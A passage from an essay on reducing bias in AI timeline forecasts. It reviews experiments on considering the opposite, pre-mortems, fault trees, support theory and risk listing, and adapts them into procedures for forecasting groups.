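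Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test a first impression of someone's personality. In both, participants prompted to consider the opposite showed less bias than those told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. So a forecaster will probably get more from a specific flipped question than from a general resolution to be balanced. But the experiments measured bias in how people handled evidence, not whether their forecasts became more accurate.

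Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, measured accuracy, although with general-knowledge questions. They recruited 73 people and analysed the answers of 68. Each person first answered ten questions by choosing between two answers and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice was right. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason.

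Listing reasons lowered average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7% and raised the share of correct answers from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence (the gap between the two) shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, improved from 0.246 to 0.209 (lower is better). Guessing at random with 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so people did barely better than that before they listed reasons.

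A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they wrote reasons after choosing an answer but before stating a probability. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, another a reason contradicting it, and the last group one of each. The calibration score in the table measures how far stated probabilities were from the actual share of correct answers, and lower is better.

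| Reasons written | People analysed | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration score, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons improved calibration, because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Their results are less clear-cut. The improvement was statistically significant only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons, but the group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same 0.006. The fall in overconfidence was not significant in any group.

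The group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason is the most relevant to a reversal test, in which a forecaster considers both directions. Koriat and colleagues noticed that this group's contradicting reason was seldom independent of the supporting one and sometimes did little more than qualify it. They also had another 44 people write a reason for each answer before choosing, and calibration did not improve. A forecaster who writes "regulation will delay AI" and then "but regulation might be weak" is making the same mistake, because the second statement only questions the delay and doesn't add an event that would speed AI up.

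People also struggled to produce contradicting reasons. Of the 66 who had to write them, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting reasons, so the table includes only the other 55. A forecaster who can't easily think of anything that would speed AI up may take this as evidence that nothing would, when the question may only be unfamiliar.

Writing a reason down doesn't guarantee that it will affect the forecast in proportion to its strength. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength they gave to the first reason in favour of their chosen answer, with a correlation of 0.66, but the correlation with the strength of contrary reasons was about zero. This is a reason to ask for a number in a reversal test. Forecasters can easily write that faster chip supply "would matter too" and then ignore it, but if they write that it "would save two years", they have to account for those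 years in the forecast.

*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites two later studies that had trouble reproducing the main result. One of them, Fischhoff and MacGregor's *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982), extends the doubts from general knowledge to predictions about the future. In a later test with lawyers, some wrote down reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, but this did not improve their calibration.

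Even where such methods work, they may work for the wrong reason. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, two of whom had worked on the 1980 experiments, warn in *Categorical Confidence* that the few successful remedies for overconfidence seem to be directive. They may have hinted to people how to change their numbers without giving them a better sense of what they knew. The same could easily happen with AI timelines. If an organiser announces that forecasters neglect accelerating shocks and then asks what faster chip supply would do, participants can guess which way their dates should move. A fairer organiser would apply the same flipped questions to adjustments in both directions and say beforehand that either result is welcome.

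Sieck and colleagues had more success with a different procedure. People first chose between two answers. They then saw the question again with only one of the answers, imagined that it was the only one they had seen, and gave a probability from 0% to 100% that it was true. They did the same for the other answer. This reduced overconfidence in two experiments. Sieck and colleagues attribute this to people otherwise fixing on the answer that feels familiar and explaining only that one. A forecaster could borrow the method by using one page to estimate the effect of slower chip supply and another to estimate the effect of faster supply, then comparing the two only after finishing both.

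Flipped questions may also reduce the influence of other people's dates. Anchoring is the influence of a number on later estimates, even when the number is arbitrary. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts an anchor in a real-world setting and found that it influenced them less if they listed arguments against it. Someone who has just read that a well-known forecaster expects AGI in 2030 could list reasons why 2030 is wrong before settling on a date. If they would otherwise have said 2040, the list should include reasons why 2030 is too late, because reasons why it is too early would only move their date back to 2040.

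It may also help to consider alternatives other than the opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that thinking through any plausible alternative outcome leads people to imagine several more, and tested this in three experiments in which people explained hypothetical outcomes. A forecaster who answers a flipped question about chip supply considers only one alternative, which may be too narrow to bring to mind an event missing from the forecast.

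## Imagining that AI came much later, and much earlier, than forecast

A flipped question about chip supply helps only a forecaster who has already thought of chip supply. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that their forecast failed and look for possible causes, so they may find events that the forecast left out.

### Klein's method

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for project teams. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a typical session. Once everyone knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, people work alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep quiet about. Then each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet, until the lists run out. Afterwards, the project manager looks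 through the reasons for ways to strengthen the plan. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on Klein's 2003 book, describes a session of about an hour in which the leader pretends to see the failure in a crystal ball but cannot make out its cause.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that the project has failed and explain why, rather than discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique. Klein thinks this makes it safer for doubters to speak. In one of his examples, a team was working on a project to give military planners new algorithms. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a powerful shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

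In that case, people in the room already had the information, and the exercise got them to share it. A forecaster working alone has no colleagues to offend, so the exercise can help only by prompting new ideas. A group of forecasters may be more like Klein's teams, particularly if they work for an AI company that would find some forecast dates embarrassing.

Speaking in turn also puts pressure on people to sound insightful, so they may prefer a clever reason to a likely one. McDermott (2023), who first encountered the method as a new graduate at Klein's company, remembers feeling a need to say something insightful to justify being in the room. In a class McDermott attended in 2022, Klein asked for specific answers, accepted only new reasons and gave people two minutes to think of remedies.

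### Two ways for a date to be wrong

In July 2022 the forecasting platform INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, added an optional pre-mortem. Burton (2022) explains in *New features* that someone who gives an event a 75% chance is also giving a 25% chance that it won't happen, and the pre-mortem prompts them to consider that other case. Unlike a yes-or-no forecast, a predicted date can be wrong in two directions, so a forecaster needs to imagine AI arriving early as well as late.

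A LessWrong commenter suggested imagining early arrival as a cure for "overconfident pessimism". Someone who is sure that nobody will develop a certain technology in the next 50 years would imagine that it is 20 years from now and the technology exists, then explain how people got it. Another commenter replied that pretending to look back from the future had never given them a new idea, though it might work for others.

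Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a version of the premortem in which one group imagines that a decision turned out to be a disaster, the other imagines that it was a great success, and everyone writes independently. Klein also teaches a "Success Scan" in ShadowBox's online course *The Power of Pre-mortems*.

Success and disaster are poor labels for AI dates, since many people would regard very early arrival as the disaster. It is more useful to match the two outcomes by probability, which the baseline percentiles make easy. Take the earlier example of a forecaster with a 10th percentile of 2030, a median of 2036 and a 90th percentile of 2055, and count each date as the end of the year. The early group gets this prompt:

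"It is January 2031. AI that meets our definition arrived before the end of last year, and nobody disputes it. Write down how it happened."

The late group gets this one:

"It is January 2056. No AI has ever met our definition. Write down why not."

The first outcome is at least six years before the median and the second at least 19 years after it, but the forecaster has given each a 10% chance. Imagining arrival five years early and five years late would usually pair a less likely outcome with a more likely one, because timeline distributions extend much further after the median than before it.

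The two groups are explaining surprising outcomes, but neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see about one milestone in ten arrive before its 10th-percentile date.

Some forecasts have no 90th percentile. In the LEAP figures given earlier, the chance that the panel agrees AGI exists reaches only 80% by 2100. The late group would then explain why the panel hadn't agreed by 2100, which has a 20% chance. To give the early group an equally likely outcome, it would be asked to explain how the panel had agreed by 2039.

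People in the same group often have different distributions, so each should use their own dates. In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for the automated coder was June 2027, and Kokotajlo's median was five months later. An automated coder in June 2027 would have surprised Lifland but been close to what Kokotajlo expected. Lifland's early story would have covered ten months, and his late one, ending in October 2070, would have covered 44 years. The late group can expect a longer list for that reason alone, so the list's length is not evidence that late arrival is more likely.

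### Running the session

The organiser flips a coin to decide who starts with which prompt, and should announce this so that nobody takes the prompt as a hint about what the date should be. Everyone then writes in silence for the same length of time, perhaps ten minutes.

Each reason should include a cause and a rough date. The group can assess "in 2028 a company found a way to train models on a tenth of the data", but "progress was faster than people expected" only restates the prompt. The reasons also have to be consistent with the assumptions in the baseline forecast. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no deliberate slowdown in their recent forecasts, so if one of these is the baseline, a treaty that pauses AI development can't explain late arrival.

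The groups then swap prompts and write again before anyone reads anything out. This takes longer than Klein's version, but everyone imagines both outcomes.

Klein has the project manager speak first. A forecasting group would do better to draw names at random, because a reason from its best-known member could influence which reasons everyone else chooses to read aloud. Reasons for AI arriving early should alternate with reasons for it arriving late, and nobody should argue with any of them yet.

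People revise their numbers only after both lists are complete. Each person does this alone and in writing, answering the baseline question in its original wording and giving a reason for every number that changes. Leaving the forecast unchanged is an acceptable result. The group discussion comes afterwards because people who hear the group's emerging view may adopt it.

Klein's pre-mortem sets aside two minutes for remedies. Forecasters can't remedy AI's late arrival, but they could use the time to write down what they would expect to see in the next year if each story were true. Klein mentions a similar benefit for project teams, which become more alert to early signs of trouble after a pre-mortem.

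A lone forecaster can write the two stories on different days and flip a coin to decide which to write first. Language models are another source of reasons. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' evaluations of a plan with GPT-4's, though newer models have since surpassed GPT-4. The comparison was only qualitative, so it doesn't show whether a model's reasons would improve a forecast. Forecasters who consult a model before finishing their own list may end up editing its ideas instead of coming up with their own.

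### More reasons, and sometimes better ones

The evidence for pre-mortems is thin, and people often misquote its best-known number. Klein writes that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying why things would turn out as they did. Collins, in *The premortem*, reports more carefully that people produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so if someone listed thirteen instead of ten, the extra three could all be worthless.

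The stronger claim also appears in writing on forecasting. Burton recommends INFER's pre-mortem partly because such exercises are associated with "a greater ability to identify future causes", but gives no data on whether the exercises made INFER's forecasts more accurate.

Later researchers did look at quality. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Some teams had learned to do a pre-mortem and others to brainstorm, and all had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, counting it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks.

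The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that people had missed at the time. The pre-mortem teams did better here too. This is the most encouraging result for finding missing shocks, because the panel compared the lists with real events. But the 101 people formed only about 20 teams, and listing a black swan is a different task from judging its probability.

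Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, cites a similar finding by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009). In their study of 111 auditors at a large accounting firm, a pre-mortem led to more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did.

The advantage of a pre-mortem may depend on the task. In an experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by considering the worst case. The number of reasons did not differ significantly between the two methods. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method. Forecasting an AI timeline is probably more like the second task.

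### Lower confidence and its uses

Most other pre-mortem experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein (who invented the method) and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students judge a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Dickinson lists five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique and a control. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose again, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group.

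Dickinson calls this a reduction in overconfidence, but lower confidence doesn't show that the plan was worse than the students had first thought. Their confidence rebounded after they thought of solutions, so a forecaster using this method who revises halfway through a session may record a different date from one who waits until the end.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested imagined success as well as imagined failure. They showed 53 students a university notice about a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email passwords. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than in the other two groups, while those who imagined success did not differ significantly from the control group. If the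 two halves of a timeline exercise had similarly unequal effects, they wouldn't cancel out. The study is only weak evidence of such an imbalance, though, because 53 students in three groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect of imagined success.

In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in a group. This is mildly reassuring for people who forecast alone, though the sample was again small.

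*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports by far the largest tests, three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. In the main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves health goals. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants imagined a result and listed at least two reasons for it. The pre-mortem group imagined a bad result, a second group imagined a good one, and a third group imagined a result with no hint of whether it was good or bad. Some studies also had a control group that skipped this exercise.

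The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. Everyone had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, but the pre-mortem group used it no more than the others did. Gandhi and colleagues presented the work in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022, and no full paper seems to have followed.

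The sports studies are closer to AI forecasting than any study of a plan, since people predicting the playoffs can't affect who wins. But participants in the sports studies still rated how well they expected to do. Gandhi and colleagues report results for confidence, blame and later action, but not for accuracy. People who become less confident in a prediction but don't change it will be wrong just as often.

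Forecasters can reasonably blame outside causes when the subject is AI, because nearly all the causes are outside their control. The corresponding mistake would be to explain every imagined miss by an event in the world and none by a fault in the forecast. A forecaster who imagines 2056 without transformative AI and writes "war over Taiwan" can leave the rest of their reasoning unchanged. Writing "The benchmarks I relied on were a poor guide to real work" is less comfortable and would change much more of the forecast. For the story in which AI came early, the equivalent might be "I assumed that AI agents would need continual learning, and they didn't." Each forecaster should name at least one such fault for each prompt.

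People can also write good reasons and then ignore them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) that did pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were about games being too complex, for instance having too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. A timeline exercise could easily end the same way, with two good lists of reasons and an unchanged forecast, unless it includes a scheduled time to revisit the numbers.

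A field test with 52 Army cadets, also at Michigan Tech, measured performance as well as opinions and had a better practical outcome. The cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a pre-mortem for half and a standard military procedure for checking plans for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation, and took no longer to plan or to finish. But the pre-mortem helped the cadets because they could act on what they had thought of. A forecaster who thinks of a chip shortage can't prevent it, and benefits only by giving it the right probability.

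### Imagining an event can make it seem more likely

Researchers who study pre-mortems usually count lower confidence as a benefit, but other psychologists have described a very similar effect as a distortion. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything about the election.

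In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. Carroll thought that imagining an event makes it easier to picture later, and that people treat this ease as a sign of likelihood, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This is a problem for early-arrival exercises, because if imagining alone can shift a forecast, someone whose probability of early AI rises during the session may be responding to having pictured it rather than to any of the reasons on the page.

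The same effect may explain part of what Veinott and colleagues found. Their students who listed only cons were also thinking of reasons for failure, but the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much. Collins reports that the researchers partly credited the pre-mortem's assumption that failure had certainly happened. Project planners tend to be too optimistic, so lowering their confidence probably makes their estimates more accurate. But people disagree about whether AI forecasts are usually too early or too late, so pushing them in one direction could create the bias it was meant to remove.

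Repetition can strengthen the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine 90 positive, negative or neutral encounters that might happen to them in the next five years, each involving a person, a place and an object they knew. The next day they imagined half of the encounters three more times. Ten minutes later they imagined all 90 once more and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5.

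| Type of encounter | Average plausibility, imagined once that day | Average plausibility, imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Only the emotional encounters became significantly more plausible. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in how easily the scenes came to mind (a correlation of 0.42), how detailed they were (0.38) and how emotionally arousing they were (0.59). These correlations don't show which of the three, if any, made the encounters seem more plausible. Private meetings are also very different from the arrival of a technology, so the result may not apply to AI forecasts.

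Still, the result is a reason to keep the stories dull. In its version of the exercise, Farnam Street encourages people to write a story in as much detail as possible. That may help with a business decision, but in a timeline exercise a gripping account of machines taking over in 2030 would have the qualities associated with higher plausibility in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment. The matching account of 2056, in which data centres were slow to get power and several methods disappointed, may be much less exciting. The early story could then influence people more, even though both groups followed the same rules. A bare sequence of causes and dates, without scenes, should reduce the difference.

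Dickinson proposes repeating the pre-mortem halfway through a project. Forecasters who repeat theirs should start from scratch each time, because going over last year's story could make it seem more plausible without any new evidence.

People may also give too little weight to an outcome because they struggle to imagine it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments with mock jurors, who gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Shocks that would speed up AI are hard to name in advance, so a group that writes only two lines for the early prompt shouldn't treat its short answer as evidence against early arrival.

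Having everyone imagine both outcomes is less likely to distort the median than the width of the forecast. Suppose the exercise raises the probability they give each tail from 10% to 18%, only because they have pictured it. The median can stay where it was, but they now give the old 80% interval only a 64% chance of containing the arrival date, so the new 80% interval has to be wider. This would, by luck, improve the forecasts of the many people whose intervals are too narrow, but it would worsen the forecast of someone whose interval was already about right.

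A forecaster has a better reason to move a tail when one of the stories exposes a contradiction in their estimates. Suppose the forecaster who gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 writes that a company automated most of its AI research in 2028 and used it to build transformative AI two years later. Asked about the steps separately, the forecaster gives the first a 40% chance and the second a 35% chance if the first happens. This route alone then has a 14% chance, more than the 10% the forecaster gave all routes together. The forecaster has to change either the 10% or one of the estimates for the steps, however vivid the story was.

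An organiser can also measure how much imagining an outcome changes people's forecasts. After the first round of writing, before the groups swap prompts, everyone records their current probability of arrival by a fixed year. Suppose 40 forecasters began with an average of 10% for arrival by the end of 2030, and after one round the early group averages 17% and the late group 9%. Because the forecasters were assigned to groups by coin toss and haven't heard anyone else's reasons, the eight-point gap comes largely from the outcome each group imagined, apart from chance differences between the groups. If the averages after the swap and the reading are 13% and 12%, the order of the prompts no longer matters much, although both averages may still be too high. If the gap is still eight points, the organiser should not treat either group's average as an improvement on the original 10%.

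## Listing delaying and accelerating events in equal measure

A story about AI arriving early or late usually depends on one or two events. Forecasters who want to consider more can list equal numbers of events that would speed AI up and events that would delay it. Some published lists cover only one direction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, list things that could derail AI progress, including wars and pandemics. *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Gettel, 2026) covers both directions to estimate when AI will cross the AGI threshold. The form of a list can change people's estimates even when the events stay the same, so small details of the procedure matter.

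### Writing and pooling the lists

Before naming any events, each person writes down the total probability that something outside their main story will delay AI by at least a year, and the total probability that something outside it will bring AI forward by at least a year. Both totals cover shocks that happen within a set period, here January 2027 to December 2030.

Everyone then works alone and lists three delaying events and three accelerating ones, tossing a coin to decide which kind to list first. Each entry needs a date window, the probability that the event happens within it, and the effect on the arrival date if it does. The forecaster with a median of 2036 might write the list below, shown with invented numbers. All six events have the same window as the totals, because a longer window would by itself make an event more likely.

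| Event between January 2027 and December 2030 | Probability | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| War or a blockade stops Taiwan's exports of advanced chips for at least six months | 8% | 2 years later |
| A US law requires companies to get a licence before training their largest models | 20% | 1 year later |
| Worldwide spending on AI data centres falls by half within a year | 15% | 18 months later |
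| One new method cuts the computing power needed to train a leading model by 90% | 15% | 2 years earlier |
| The US or Chinese government spends $100 billion in a year on its own programme to build AGI | 10% | 1 year earlier |
| AI raises a leading company's research pace to five times its historical rate | 20% | 3 years earlier |

The earlier formula for temporary changes of pace can help fill in the last column. For example, if the fall in spending halved the pace of progress for three years, it would delay AI by 18 months.

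A forecaster whose main story already has AI making research five times faster by 2030 should drop the last row, and could add a delaying event in which the speed-up stalls at two times. Likewise, "no war over Taiwan" isn't an accelerating event if the main story has no war.

Both sides should have the same level of detail, preferably one sentence per event with a checkable threshold. "Regulation" is too vague. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panelists instead forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Accelerating events can be equally specific. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of LEAP questions about AI speeding up its own development, which some experts believe will lead to an explosion of capabilities. A list that pairs "a major government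 restricts a model release" with "scientific surprises" gives more detail to the delaying side, even if both sides have the same number of events.

The organiser next copies every entry onto one sheet, without names, and merges the duplicates. Two entries are duplicates if the same event would make both true, as a blockade would for "China blockades Taiwan" and "the West loses access to Taiwanese chips". Each side also gets a last row for anything else that would move the date by at least a year. Everyone then works alone again to estimate a probability and an effect for every row.

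Merging duplicate events will probably leave the two sides unequal. Suppose eight people each write three events per side. The 24 delays might shrink to 7 because nearly everyone names Taiwan and regulation, while the 24 accelerating events shrink only to 13. The difference would reflect greater agreement about which delays to name, and wouldn't mean that accelerating shocks are more common.

### Missing events and split events

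A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. In one test, experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons a car might not start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

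Another group of mechanics saw the tree with three of the main branches removed. They should have moved all the cars from those branches into "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have, even though the mechanics knew that ignitions fail.

Forecasters reading a list of delays are probably worse off, since nobody knows all the ways AI could arrive early or late. If the list contains six delays and one accelerating event, they are unlikely to give "anything else" enough probability to cover the missing events. This is the best experimental reason for making people look for both delaying and accelerating events.

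*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Listing a blockade and an invasion of Taiwan in separate rows could therefore lead people to overestimate the danger to chip supplies, which is why the organiser merges duplicates before anyone judges the pooled list. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so an organiser with little time should look for missing and split events before worrying about slight differences in sentence length between the two sides.

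### Why naming events makes them seem more likely

To explain effects like these, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people give a higher probability to someone dying of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

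In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s(H) is the support for H, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. Now suppose H consists of two cases, H₁ and H₂, that cannot both be true. Then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The first term is the support for a description that doesn't mention the cases. The middle term is the support for a description that names both, which Brenner and Koehler call an explicit disjunction. The last term is the total support when people assess each case separately. Naming the cases may raise support by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten or by drawing their attention to ones they had neglected.

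Suppose that, for the forecaster with a median of 2036, arrival by then and arrival later each have a support of 5. The judged probability of arrival by 2036 is 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or 50%. If a list of delays raises the support for later arrival to 7.5, that probability falls to 5 ÷ (5 + 7.5), or 40%. The median moves past 2036, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. If an equally effective list of accelerating events raises the support for arrival by 2036 to 7.5 as well, the probability returns to 50%.

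Equal lists can still change a forecast, though. The same forecaster gives only a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, which corresponds to support of 1 for and 9 against. If naming events multiplies both by 1.5, the probability stays at 10%. If it adds 1 to both, the probability rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17%. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, so even an equal list could make an unlikely early date seem more likely.

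The totals written at the start help to detect such effects. Suppose the forecaster put the chance of at least one delaying shock at 30%. If the three delays in the table are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.92 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 37%, before counting any other delays. The forecaster has to change either the total or the entries. The higher figure may be better if the list includes an event the forecaster had forgotten. But if they had considered all three events before giving the 30%, splitting the possibility into cases has probably inflated the estimate.

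The probabilities people give to an event and its opposite don't always add up to 100%, although support theory implies that they do. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which judged probabilities sometimes added up to too much and sometimes to too little, and proposes an extension of the theory to allow for this. So it helps to ask forecasters separately for the chance that AI arrives by 2036 and the chance that it doesn't. If a forecaster's answers add up to 90%, they should correct them before using either.

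### When a longer list makes the events seem less likely

The effort of writing a long list can have the opposite effect to reading one, so asking for long lists isn't necessarily safest, even though people overlook whatever a list leaves out. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who had to find twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding so many examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

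The same thing can happen with predictions. *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence* (Jørgensen, 2010) describes a 2004 experiment by Sanna and Schwarz in which students listed either three or twelve ways they might fail an upcoming exam. The students who listed twelve expected better results and were significantly more over-optimistic about when they would finish preparing.

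Jørgensen ran four experiments to see whether software professionals would do the same, randomly assigning participants in each to spend less or more effort identifying risks immediately before making their estimates. The developers estimated how many hours they would need to build a simple system and how likely the project was to succeed. The project managers estimated only the chance that next year's edition of a conference they were attending would succeed.

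In the table, the figure for the group that did less work on risks comes first. Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large in the predicted direction if the extra work had no effect.

| Participants | Average number of risks | Median estimate of hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 and 3.0 | 160 and 150 (p = 0.3) | 80% and 80% (p = 0.10) |
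| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 and 3.4 | 120 and 80 (p = 0.2) | 80% and 85% (p = 0.2) |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 and 4.1 | 316 and 200 (p = 0.09) | 70% and 80% (p = 0.05) |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 and 7.9 | not asked | 55% and 70% (p = 0.3) |

In all three experiments that asked for estimates of hours, the estimates were lower when people did more work on risks. In the Polish experiment, the extra work seems to have made the estimates less accurate. Four companies had previously built nearly the same system, with a median of about 700 hours.

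Individually, most of these differences could easily be due to chance, and the Ukrainian groups hardly differed in the number of risks they named. Jørgensen argues that the same result in four countries is unlikely to be an accident. Combining the p-values with Stouffer's method gives about 0.06 for the hours and 0.02 for the chance of success, which is suggestive but far from conclusive for such a surprising finding.

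There are several possible explanations. People tend to start with the worst risk, so a longer list ends with something trivial, and the last item may have too much influence on how risky the project feels. Of the 25 Polish developers who did more work on risks, 15 rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated their last one that way. People may also find it reassuring to struggle to think of another risk, as the exam students seem to have done. Or the work may give people an illusion of control. Among the Vietnamese developers, 79% of those who did more work on risks rated their competence for the task as good or very good, compared with 60% of the others.

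Most AI forecasters have no control over the events they forecast, so they are less likely to have an illusion of control. The Norwegian project managers had no control over the conference either, and their estimates still differed by 15 points, but there were only 29 of them. Jørgensen chose simple systems so that extra work would be unlikely to uncover an important new risk, and accepts that discovering one would make estimates more realistic. With AI timelines, the fourth or fifth event on a list could well be such a discovery.

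The participants in these experiments listed only things that could go wrong. If the effect also applies when people list both delaying and accelerating events, it will be strongest for whichever kind is harder to list, probably accelerating events. A forecaster asked for ten of each could list ten delays easily, struggle after the fourth accelerating event, and conclude that AI is unlikely to come early. The exercise would then worsen the neglect of accelerating events that it was meant to correct.

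Support theory seems to predict the reverse, that naming more events makes them seem more likely. The difference may be that people in the support theory and fault tree experiments judged descriptions someone else had written, while Jørgensen's participants had to think of the risks themselves. If so, writing too many events for the shock list could make shocks seem unlikely, while judging a long pooled list could make them seem too likely. Each person therefore writes only three events per side and gets the rest from colleagues. The initial totals are a check on overestimates from the pooled list.

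Jørgensen recommends a different order of work to keep the feeling of risk out of the estimate:

1. Estimate the hours needed if nothing much goes wrong.
2. Identify the risks and the expected effect of each.
3. Add these effects to the estimate.
4. Add a buffer for risks that nobody has identified.

With this method, a longer list of risks always raises the estimate. That would help typical software developers, who underestimate, but Jørgensen had not yet tested the method when the paper appeared. For an AI timeline, the first step is the main story, and the next two steps must also subtract time for accelerating events. The buffer needs the most care, because one that can only add time is the one-sided allowance for unknown unknowns that a reversal test is meant to catch. In a two-sided list, the "anything else" row on each side replaces the buffer.

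### LEAP's question about enabling and blocking factors

In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a two-sided question of this kind: which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040? The panel had 339 experts when Tetlock and Karger (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's announcement doesn't report the panelists' answers, but refers readers to LEAP's website for the question details and an analysis of the panelists' reasons.

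The question names both enabling and blocking factors, which reminds people to consider both directions. But because it fixes the year at 2040, the two kinds of factor explain outcomes that aren't equally likely. The panel's median answers on AGI, given earlier, imply roughly a one in five chance that most panelists will agree by 2040 that AGI exists. For a typical expert, then, the blocking factors explain the more likely outcome. An expert could name five of each and still think AGI by 2040 unlikely. A forecaster who borrows the question could replace 2040 with their own median date, so that the two outcomes are equally likely.

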